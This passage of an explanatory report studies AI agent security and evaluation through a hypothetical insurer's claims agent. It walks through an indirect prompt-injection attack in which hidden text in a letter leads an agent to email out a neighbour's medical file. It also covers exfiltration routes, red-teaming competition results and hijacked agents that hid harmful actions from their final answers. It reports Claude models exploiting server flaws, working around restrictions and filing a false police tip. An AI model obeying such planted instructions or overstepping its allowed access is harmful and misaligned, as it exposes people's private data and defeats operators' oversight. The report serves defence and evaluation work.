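Rodríguez and colleagues checked their results against longer simulated tasks. Refusal rates differed from those in the single-exchange test by about six percentage points on average. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, refusing 32% of the longer tasks compared with 8% of the single exchanges. When Llama did call a harmful tool, it completed every part of the task only 6% of the time, compared with 59% for Gemma-4-31B.

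Automatic scoring adds smaller errors. Cartagena and Teixeira detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Their labels matched a second model's in 97.1% of cases, and nearly all the mismatches were refusals that the search had missed. Their rules for forbidden calls also flagged 3.8% of legitimate requests, though the rate was 14.2% for DeepSeek. Gupta and colleagues' rules flagged at most 3.4% of benign runs. Errors of that size could change the order of two similar models, but they could not produce Qwen's 150 unsafe calls.

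### What a stronger system prompt changes

An operator can reduce the gap without changing the weights by adding safety reminders to the system prompt. Gupta and colleagues split their requests equally among three system prompts: a neutral one, one with explicit safety reminders, and one that encouraged tool use. Compared with the neutral prompt, the safety reminders cut conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

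Cartagena and Teixeira added a few sentences telling each model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool. For all six models, this raised the share of runs with no forbidden call.

| Model | Encouraged to use tools | Neutral prompt | Told to check authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 80% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 31% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50% | 21% | 38% |

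With the same weights and tools, a few sentences in the prompt changed GPT-5.2's result by 57 percentage points. DeepSeek's result was odd because it made fewer tool calls when the prompt encouraged it to use tools, and a run with no calls counts as safe.

Even the best prompts did not prevent every failure. With the authorisation instruction, models still refused in their text but attempted the forbidden call anyway in 219 runs. Nawal and colleagues tried warnings in the system prompt, in the tool description and in both. The warnings reduced harmful calls by an average of 14 percentage points, but with both in place the models still made the call on 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

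A system prompt, like a filter published with the weights, does nothing against someone who can remove it. The insurer could use one to warn its agent against opening a neighbour's medical file for a curious employee. The warning would make this less likely, but other text the agent reads could weaken its effect, including letters from strangers that may contain instructions.

Software can block forbidden calls whether or not the model follows the prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that did this and also removed personal data from what the tools returned. They detected no drop in how often the models attempted forbidden calls when it was on. But with the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call and then revealed personal data in its answer fell for every model, by 6 to 31 percentage points.

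## Hostile instructions and the authority an agent holds

Agent hijacking, which researchers also call indirect prompt injection, is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent uses its permissions for the attacker. Software can block the tool calls an operator has forbidden, but an attacker may need only the permitted ones. The insurer's agent, for example, is allowed to look up policies and send email because it needs both to handle claims.

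### A claims letter with hidden instructions

Suppose a fraudster wants to see the medical history of a neighbour who has a policy with the same insurer. He uploads a claims letter about a burst pipe. Below the signature, in white text on a white page, he adds a paragraph that tells the software to fetch the neighbour's file and email it to a loss adjuster, at an address that is really his own. If the attack works, it goes like this:

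1. The harness combines the house rules, the letter and the policy terms into one input for the model.
2. The model processes the hidden paragraph along with everything else, and treats it as an instruction.
3. The model writes a tool call that requests the neighbour's record.
4. The harness checks whether the agent may read policy records. It may, so the harness fetches the record and adds it to the model's input.
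5. The model writes another tool call, this time for an email to the fraudster with the record attached, and the harness sends it.
6. The model drafts a polite reply about the burst pipe. A clerk who reads only that reply sees nothing wrong.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to the model receiving everything through a single input. The insurer's rules and the stranger's letter both arrive as text, and nothing reliably separates instructions from information.

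The fraudster had no access to the neighbour's file, but the agent did. Security engineers call it a "confused deputy" problem when someone with few privileges gets a trusted program with more privileges to act for them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that the audit log may then look legitimate, because the actions come from a trusted account.

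### What data theft requires

The fraudster's plan depends on the agent having access to private data, reading content from strangers and being able to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the insurer removes any one of the three, the threat model changes even though the weights stay the same.

| What the insurer removes | One way to do it | What the hidden paragraph could still do |
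|---|---|---|
| Private data | Let the agent open only the policy that the letter is about | Send out the fraudster's own record |
| Content from strangers | Have clerks enter the facts of each claim in a form | Nothing, because the agent never reads the letter |
| A way to send data out | Remove email and web access | Alter the claims database, or release a payment |

The last row shows that the trifecta covers data theft but not every kind of hijacking. A hijacked agent that can release £500 can cost the insurer money without reading anyone's medical history.

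Ways for data to leak are also easy to overlook. Even a tool that only reads web pages can leak data, because the agent can add a claimant's details to the end of a web address and the attacker's server will record the request. Willison describes how Anthropic guards against this in Claude's chat product by having the web-reading tool open only the exact addresses that the user typed or Claude's search tool returned, not ones the model assembled. Such a rule works however persuasive the hidden text is, but it has to cover every case, and a researcher, Ayush Paul, found one that Anthropic's rule had missed.

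### How often hijacking works

In January 2025, CAISI tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model and tested them on held-out tasks, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The weights were the same throughout, so a low success rate for existing attacks is poor evidence of how well an agent would resist an attacker willing to write new ones.

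That September, CAISI compared agents built on different models. NIST reports that agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. The ratio suggests a large difference between the models, but it doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%, and an insurer would treat those two cases very differently.

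GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tested it in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. For each model, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 public attacks in a trial round, then used them on new scenarios. They never hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This adaptive test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

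CAISI downloaded the open-weight models and ran them on its own servers without adding safeguards. It accessed the American models through APIs, with their vendors' usual safeguards in place. Differences among the open-weight models therefore come mainly from their weights, but the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models may come partly from the vendors' software.

### A competition with 13 models

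The largest body of evidence comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 271,588 attempts by 464 people to hijack 13 models. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the participant fill in one piece of outside content, such as an email. An attack succeeded if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in its final answer.

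Participants succeeded in about 3% of attempts (8,648 times) and hijacked every model at least once. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models faced the same scenarios, except that three couldn't process images and skipped the ones that involved operating a screen. Most models faced a similar number of attackers, who knew them only by false names. The 17-fold range is therefore good evidence that the choice of model matters.

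A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists hijacking. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but Gemini's hijacking rate was nearly twice Kimi's. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes the same point and recommends such competitions for comparing the risks of different models.

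The same model's hijacking rate also depended on the kind of agent it was part of. Participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.9% of attempts when it called text-based tools and in 16.2% when it operated a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Across all 13 models, the rate was highest for text-based tools, at 4.8%, and lowest for coding, at 2.5%. These differences can't be attributed to the harness alone, because the tasks and the places where the hostile instructions were hidden also changed.

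The headline rates could overstate or understate the insurer's risk. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which tool call they needed to produce, whereas a fraudster would have to guess. But the rates leave out most attacks that did harm without hiding it, and a payment to a fraudster is lost even if the agent mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the agent's answer concealed it in only about half of those.

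Dziemian and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks, in which the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An insurer can't count on an unusual choice of model to protect against attacks written for a popular one.

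The competition tested models from 2025, and Gray Swan has repeated it several times since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, also describes a three-week bug bounty for hijacking production agent harnesses. Participants attack the software that people use, so the results should be better evidence about deployed agents than tests in purpose-built scenarios.

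### Five hundred hostile letters

A low success rate per letter can still produce a high chance of a break-in. If each hostile document has probability p of hijacking the agent, and the agent reads n of them, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 1% success rate and 500 hostile documents, this gives

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or about a 99% chance. An insurer that receives 3,000 letters a week would reach 500 hostile ones within a year if only about one letter in 300 carried an attack.

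The calculation assumes that the letters succeed or fail independently. If the fraudster sent identical copies and the model always reacted to them in the same way, 500 letters would give him the same 1% chance as one. Real attacks fall somewhere in between. In its January 2025 tests, CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. If every try had been independent with a 57% chance, success would have been almost certain. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others, and repetition helped less with those. A fraudster can bring his attempts closer to independence by rewriting the letter each time.

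Better weights offer limited protection against this many attempts. Halving the success rate from 1% to 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.5's rate in the competition, lowers the chance of at least one success in 500 letters from 99% to about 92%. The insurer can do more by limiting what a fraudster can gain from each success. At a 1% success rate, it should expect five successes. If each leads to one payment of up to £500, the expected loss is at most £2,500. But if the agent has access to the whole policy database, a single success could let the fraudster copy all of it.

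### Hijacking a self-hosted agent

A hidden instruction reaches the model through the text it reads, so the attack works the same way no matter whose servers run the model. CAISI's automated system attacked GLM-5.2 while the model was running on CAISI's own servers. An insurer that self-hosts keeps its letters away from an outside vendor but still gives its agent every letter that a stranger sends.

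Self-hosting can give an operator false confidence that data will stay inside the company. Blocking the model server's internet connections is enough for a model that only drafts replies, but not for an agent with an email tool. The tool passes messages to the company's mail server, which needs internet access to send mail outside the company. A hijacked agent can therefore email a medical file to a stranger without the model's server connecting to the internet.

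Open weights also let an attacker test an attack before sending it. A fraudster who learns that the insurer uses GLM-5.2 can download the same weights, build a rough copy of the claims system and rewrite his letter until it works, without anyone at the insurer seeing the failed drafts. He still has to guess the insurer's own rules and the names of the tools, so a letter that works on his copy may fail on the real system.

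The insurer may also have to replace protections that came with a vendor's product. Anthropic's rule on web addresses is part of Claude's web-reading tool, so a firm that connects a downloaded model to its own web tool has no such rule until someone writes one. In return, the insurer's engineers control the whole route and can configure the mail server to accept the agent's messages only if they go to the address on the claimant's file. They could impose the same limit on an agent that calls a vendor's API, provided its tools run on the insurer's machines.

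### Unintended actions without an attacker

An agent can also misuse its access when nobody has tried to hijack it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

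Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form and sent it to the police, indicating that it might have information. This required only a vague task, a working form and live internet access, not hostile instructions on the page.

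These cases show that such behaviour happens, but not how often. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs they affected. A rate is available from a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, but the model had been told to carry out an attack, which is a very different task from answering claims letters.

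In four other incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The weights produced the attacks, and a fault in the deployment let those attacks reach real targets.

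Anthropic responded to its October findings by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably. That removed the danger to outside websites without retraining Claude. The workarounds are also relevant to the insurer, whose list of granted permissions may understate what its agent can do, because an agent that finds a forgotten password or an unlocked server may use it.

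### Does deployment practice matter more than the model?

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, September 2026) argues that it does. The study simulated a small Hong Kong asset management firm whose agent had to email quarterly results to clients. The database held 415 invented contacts, of whom only 14 were professional investors and current clients who had agreed to receive marketing. A simulated manager then sent six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, but never told the agent to break a rule.

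Voroshilov tested two system prompts. One listed the three conditions for being on the mailing list, while the other described the agent's job only as helping with client communications and reporting. With the vague prompt, the agent emailed people it shouldn't have in 13 of 15 runs, and in the worst run it contacted 220 people. With the conditions listed, it did so in 4 of 15 runs under the same six messages. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15, which matches its result for a milder version with three messages.) If the prompt made no difference, a gap this large would occur in about one in 400 experiments.

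The study supports the claim that the prompt matters, but not that it matters more than the model, because Voroshilov barely varied the model. Nearly all the runs used "deepseek-chat", an API name that doesn't identify a version. He tried a second model, GPT-4o, in only two runs, both with the vague prompt, and both hit the step limit before finishing. To compare the two effects, he would have needed to test several models with both prompts. The competition compared many models on shared scenarios and found a large difference between them.

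The two studies also concern different threats. Voroshilov's agent faced pressure from its own manager, not instructions hidden in a document. A clear prompt may help less against hidden instructions.

Voroshilov's tests of other controls are more useful to the insurer. When software checked every email against the mailing conditions before sending it, the agent never contacted an ineligible person, even with the vague prompt. It tried two to 12 times in each run, and the software blocked every attempt. But without clear instructions the agent wasted many steps on blocked emails, and in two runs it reached nobody. Adding a clear purpose and a search tool that returned only eligible contacts roughly halved the steps. Voroshilov designed these controls himself and has a commercial interest in advising firms on them, but he has published the code and logs so others can check the results.

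### Defences in the weights, the harness and the permissions

Several defences could have stopped the letter about the burst pipe, at different points and under different people's control.

| Where the defence sits | Example | Effect on the letter | Who can change it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training to ignore instructions found in documents | The model is less likely to request the neighbour's file | The developer, or anyone who fine-tunes the model | A differently worded letter works |
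| Harness | A check on each tool call before it runs | The harness blocks the email to an unknown address | Whoever runs the harness | The check misses a case, or a clerk approves the call without looking |
| Permissions | Access to one policy at a time | The database refuses to release the neighbour's file | The operator | Somebody grants wider access to save time |

Training helps, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show, but every model in the competition was still vulnerable to some attacks. Because some attacks worked across many models, Dziemian and colleagues conclude that deployed agents also need protection outside the model.

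A harness can use another model as the check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A classifier can recognise attacks that no fixed rule anticipated, but it can also make mistakes, and an attacker can try to make a request look harmless.

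Human approval may fail to stop an attack made up of small steps that each look reasonable. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack that began with a request to summarise a web page and continued through steps such as following a redirect and unpacking an archive. Since mid-August 2026, Claude Code has by default chosen and run its own tools without asking, and nobody approved these steps. But each was defensible on its own, so a person who saw them one at a time might have approved them all. The insurer's clerk will do better with one clear question at the end, such as whether to send this file to this address, than with a dozen technical ones along the way.

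Permissions are the most dependable of the three because they don't rely on anybody recognising an attack. Willison quotes Anthropic's reasoning that if a password never enters a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach), neither an attacker nor a model that has found a "creative" path can steal it from there. The same limit therefore protects against both the fraudster's letter and the unintended actions in Anthropic's October report.

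The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend granting an agent the least access its task requires, issuing credentials that expire when the job ends, and checking authority at each request instead of once at startup. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and that the agent should be unable to alter its own logs, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

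The agencies would probably object to the insurer's agent altogether. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and even sorting claims letters means reading about people's injuries. Many firms will ignore this cautious advice because the work they most want to automate involves customers' data.

An insurer that goes ahead can still split the work so that no copy of the model both reads strangers' letters and has tools. One copy, which has no tools, reads each letter and fills in a form with fixed fields for the policy number, the date, the type of damage and the amount claimed. A second copy, which can look up the policy and prepare a payment, sees only the completed form. The form has no field for an email address or a free-text instruction, so the fraudster's hidden paragraph cannot reach the second copy. He could still trick the first copy into entering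 the wrong policy number or too large an amount, so a clerk should compare the form with the letter before the insurer pays.

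## What an evaluation should state about deployment

An insurer that limits its agent in these ways will want evidence that the limits work, and published evaluations are the easiest place to look. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as an office assistant and found that public attacks never hijacked it. To judge whether this seemingly favorable finding applies to a claims agent, the insurer has to compare the two deployments, which it can do only if the evaluators described the one they tested.

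### Weights, endpoints and agent systems

When people say they have tested a model, they may have tested the weights, an endpoint or a complete agent system.

To test the weights, an evaluator runs them on machines the evaluator controls and records the settings. Weights can't produce output without a serving stack, so the evaluator tests them in a plain deployment that another laboratory could rebuild. To test an endpoint, the evaluator sends requests to a company's API and scores the replies, which also reflect any hidden prompts, filters and server faults. A test of an agent system also covers the harness, tools, permissions and the people who approve its actions.

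| Object tested | A claim the test could support | A claim it could not support |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | This file, at this precision and with these settings, refused 60% of our harmful requests | The vendor's API refuses 60% of them |
| Endpoint | This model name refused 90% of our harmful requests in the first week of July | A downloaded copy refuses 90% of them |
| Agent system | With these tools and permissions, 300 hostile letters led to no wrong payment | The same model is safe in another firm's agent |

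Outsiders can't download a closed model, so they have to use its endpoint or persuade the developer to give them special access. When they compare an open-weight model with a closed one, they therefore often test the first using its weights and the second through an endpoint.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

The appendix to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a good example of disclosure because it lets readers work out what each result describes. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and didn't query Z.ai's API or any other company's. It warns that tests of those APIs might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". That makes sense, because a filter added by a host changes how often the model appears to refuse but not how well it does algebra.

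CAISI, a government evaluator, ran the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to serve FP8. CAISI had to infer this from a listing on OpenRouter, a third-party website.

The appendix also covers the processors, the sampling settings, the harness and the budget for each agent task. CAISI measures the budget in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

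Total input is much larger than unique input because the harness resends the earlier steps to the model each time. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique tokens, and the repeated history brings its total input to 10 million. Its weighted count is 200,000 for output, 92,000 for unique input and 200,000 for total input. That adds up to 492,000, almost all of the 500,000 weighted tokens that CAISI allowed on one coding benchmark. An operator that lets its agent run longer might see it finish more tasks.

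Small choices in how the tests were run changed the scores. CAISI used an answer template from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and budget. Without these notes, a reader comparing the published scores might mistake a difference in harness for a difference between models.

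CAISI changed the safeguards on the American models to suit the question.

| Tests | American models, through APIs | GLM-5.2, on CAISI's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | System-level safeguards off | No system-level safeguards |
| Hijacking and refusals | System-level safeguards on, as the public gets them | No system-level safeguards, as in a self-hosted copy |

All the models kept their trained refusals throughout. CAISI used the capability tests to measure how much each model could do, and a filter that blocked half the hacking tasks would have made a strong model look weak. It used the refusal tests to find out what someone trying to misuse the model would encounter.

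CAISI ran the refusal tests on the American models only with the filters on, so its results can't distinguish refusals by the models from blocking by the vendors' filters. Running the tests again with the filters off would have separated the two. A run through Z.ai's API would have shown whether the company adds effective safeguards.

The appendix also omits the hash of the weights file, the name of the serving software and the dates of the runs. These omissions matter when two results disagree. CAISI's report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% (±0.9 points) on ExploitBench, while the assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI published two weeks later gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. The later assessment doesn't explain the difference, which could be due to chance or a changed setting.

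### Checking the server before trusting the score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that evaluators who host a model themselves are at particular risk of running it badly. It lists quantization, bugs in the serving software and a wrongly configured chat template among the possible causes. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

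CAISI (2026) ran this check in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, using a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score. It repeated the check for GLM-5.2 and added a mathematics competition, partly to confirm that the FP8 version had not lost much accuracy.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which included private tests, it performed like a model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek could reasonably have blamed CAISI's servers for this difference, but the GPQA-Diamond check makes the choice of benchmarks a more likely explanation.

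Reproducing one score is still a coarse check. GLM-5.2's score on GPQA-Diamond had a standard error of 2 percentage points, so rounding the weights could have lowered it by two or three points without anyone noticing. GPQA-Diamond's science questions don't require tool calls, so a server that garbled every tool call could pass. If the model will use tools, the insurer's engineers should also reproduce a published score on an agent benchmark.

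One result in the same DeepSeek evaluation, the cost comparison, applies to DeepSeek's API rather than to the weights. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It ran V4 Pro on its own processors but calculated the cost from the prices DeepSeek charges API customers. An insurer that hosted the model would pay for hardware and engineers instead, so it could use the accuracy figures but not the cost figures.

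### Kimi K3's uncertain rating

Because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run on Kimi K3, the model's overall cyber rating is less certain than other models'. CAISI calculates ratings with a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model completes a task depends on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

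Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success, and a lead of 200 points means about three times. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall rating was 800 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 999, so on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of completing, Opus 4.6 has about a 75% chance.

Kimi K3's cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, which covers one piece of browser software, while every other model's rating drew on several kinds of task. UK AISI and CAISI therefore gave Kimi K3's rating a wider margin of error. That margin accounts for the small number of tasks, but it can't account for Kimi K3 being unusually good or bad at other kinds of hacking, because the formula treats all hacking as a single ability.

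The formula also has no term for the deployment. With a better harness, the same weights would complete more tasks and the software would report a higher θ, as though the weights had improved. CAISI deals with this by using the same harnesses and token budgets for all the models it compares. Its ratings are fair comparisons under those conditions, but another harness might change the gaps between models.

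### Which results carry over

Findings about capability carry over best from one deployment to another. A model's knowledge of chemistry and skill at finding bugs are in the weights, so if GLM-5.2 completes a task on CAISI's servers, the insurer can expect it to be able to complete that task elsewhere, given similar settings. The exceptions come from the serving stack. For example, a host that shortens the maximum input can make a long task impossible. The International Network tells evaluators to name the provider because providers may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities".

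A model's refusals in one deployment mode are poor evidence that it will refuse in another. GLM-5.2 refused most cyberattack requests in chat but none of the exploit tasks it got as an agent. A refusal at a vendor's endpoint may also come from a filter, which isn't included when someone downloads the weights. But a jailbreak that works on an endpoint with its filters running will very probably also work on a downloaded copy of the same weights.

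Anyone who publishes weights also has to consider how others might modify them. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous capability a well-resourced team could extract through fine-tuning, and a closed model by what it can do as its provider deploys it. This standard is stricter for open-weight developers than for closed ones, so it is notable that staff at Z.ai, an open-weight developer, helped write it.

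Resistance to hijacking partly carries over between deployments of the same model. The tendency to obey instructions in a document comes largely from the weights, while the harness and permissions determine what the attacker gains. When CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025, the attacks it had developed for a simulated office also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking systems. So if an attack succeeds against another company's agent, an insurer using the same model should assume it might also succeed against the insurer's agent. A failed attack is weaker evidence, since the attacker may not have adapted it to the model.

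Testing a model in one deployment doesn't show how another deployment handles data. CAISI could not have learned what Z.ai records, or who reads it, by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Testing Z.ai's API wouldn't have shown this either, because a vendor's replies look the same whether it deletes the prompts or keeps them. The evidence has to come from contracts, audits and, for a self-hosted model, network tests.

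The three objects also differ in how long a result stays true. A result for a weights file remains true of that file, although attackers may later find something the evaluator missed. A result for an endpoint describes the days on which the evaluator tested it. Statistical tests for unannounced changes can extend that period, but only as far as they can detect a change. An agent system may change faster than either because the operator keeps editing prompts and connecting tools. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review and found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI after deployment, so the insurer has few established methods to follow.

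### What current guidance asks for

American guidance on evaluations is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a draft, AI 800-2, on tests that software runs and scores automatically. NIST wrote the draft for technical staff at companies that deploy AI, as well as for developers and outside evaluators. Princeton University researchers report in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that it covers how to document settings, share evaluation data and qualify claims, and that it treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.

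The Princeton researchers want NIST to add repeated runs. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and the same agent often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this variation. Suppose two agents each handle 70% of letters correctly. One always fails on the same 30%, so it gets the other 70% right in all five runs. The other fails at random, so it gets only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, right in all five. The insurer could send the letters the first agent gets wrong to a clerk, but it couldn't predict which ones the second would get wrong.

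An evaluation should state whether its claims assume human review. An agent that answers claimants' letters with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a clerk but unfit to work alone. At 3,000 letters a week, it would write about 300 wrong replies, and without a clerk to check them, they would all reach claimants.

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network builds on AI 800-2 and asks for more detail about serving. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, any known serving details and the inference settings, and to state whether safeguards were on or off, and why. The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards and agents, the tests whose results depend most on deployment, although the Network says many of the practices also suit agents.

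The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network's summary, an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real use. A developer could hardly demonstrate that, or let anyone reproduce the result, without describing the deployment it tested. But the Code is for developers, and Z.ai can't know which tools an insurer will connect, so the insurer has to do its own tests of the model with those tools.

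Guidance on agents is newer and more scattered. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from designing technical controls to sharing information publicly after an incident. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a control incident covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, but excludes actions directed by an adversary. A payment that a fraudster triggered with a hidden paragraph would therefore not count.

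Other drafts cover other parts of the problem. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), released for comment in November, classifies attacks on agents by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own aims. With *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST opened another draft for comment on 24 November. An insurer could borrow from all of them, but they don't amount to a finished standard for reporting an agent evaluation. The international network's members were still discussing open questions about how to evaluate agents when they met in Seoul in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

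### Eleven fields

Before describing the deployment, the insurer needs to decide what to find out. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose turning people's differing ideas of what matters into explicit definitions that an evaluator can measure. At the insurer, the claims manager may want fast replies, while the privacy officer wants replies that don't mention anyone else's injuries. An evaluation that measured only speed would not detect those disclosures.

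Eleven fields would cover most of what a reader needs to know about the deployment. The table shows them filled in for an insurer that uses GLM-5.2 in three ways. In the agent column, one copy of the model reads each letter and fills in a form, and another copy receives only the form.

| Field | Self-hosted drafting | Drafting through the vendor's API | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | GLM-5.2, FP8, hash on file | GLM-5.2 by name, probably FP8, hash unavailable | The same file and hash as for self-hosted drafting |
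| Host and jurisdiction | The insurer, in its home country | Z.ai, a Chinese company; server location to be confirmed in the contract | The insurer, in its home country |
| Date and version | Test dates; version of the serving software | Test dates; model name requested and model name returned | Test dates; versions of the serving software and harness |
| Prompts | House rules and chat template, saved in full | House rules, saved in full; any text Z.ai adds is unknown | Separate prompts for the two copies, with tool descriptions, saved in full |
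| Safeguards | Trained refusals, no filters | Trained refusals; Z.ai's filters unknown | Trained refusals; software checks each tool call |
| Tools | None | None | None for the copy that reads letters; policy lookup and payment preparation for the other |
| Permissions | Write a draft | Write a draft | Open one policy at a time; prepare a payment of up to £500 but not release it |
| Network access | Model server has no internet connection | Insurer's software can reach Z.ai's API | Model server has no internet connection; tools reach two internal systems |
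| Human oversight | A clerk reads and sends every draft | A clerk reads and sends every draft | A clerk compares the form with the letter and releases the payment |
| Attacker | A claimant who hides text in a letter; a dishonest employee | The same two, and anyone with access at Z.ai | A claimant who has the weights, rewrites his letter and sends it 500 times |
| Events that require a retest | New weights, precision, serving software or prompt | A notice from Z.ai, a failed endpoint check or a new prompt | Any event in the self-hosted drafting column, a new tool, wider permissions, less oversight or a new kind of attack |

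The two drafting deployments differ in who runs the model, so if the drafts get worse when the insurer moves to the API, its engineers can check the host first. They can check the tools and prompts first if the model refuses less often as an agent, because the two self-hosted deployments differ in what the model may do.

Several entries in the API column are "unknown", and it is useful to record them. The insurer can't say which file Z.ai is running or whether Z.ai adds text to prompts, so it shouldn't describe its results as properties of GLM-5.2's weights. The list of unknowns also gives the insurer questions to ask the vendor before signing a contract.

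The attacker field should state what the attacker wants, knows and can change, how many attempts they get, and whether they can adapt their attack. If an evaluation reports only "tested against prompt injection", readers can't tell whether it used old attacks or ones written for the model. In CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacks written for the model were far more successful.

An evaluation that describes oversight should state what the clerk does and how much time the clerk has. A clerk who checks 20 forms an hour against the letters provides a different safeguard from one who approves 200 an hour without opening them. The insurer could measure how well the clerk's review works by slipping a few forms with wrong amounts into the queue and counting how many the clerk catches.

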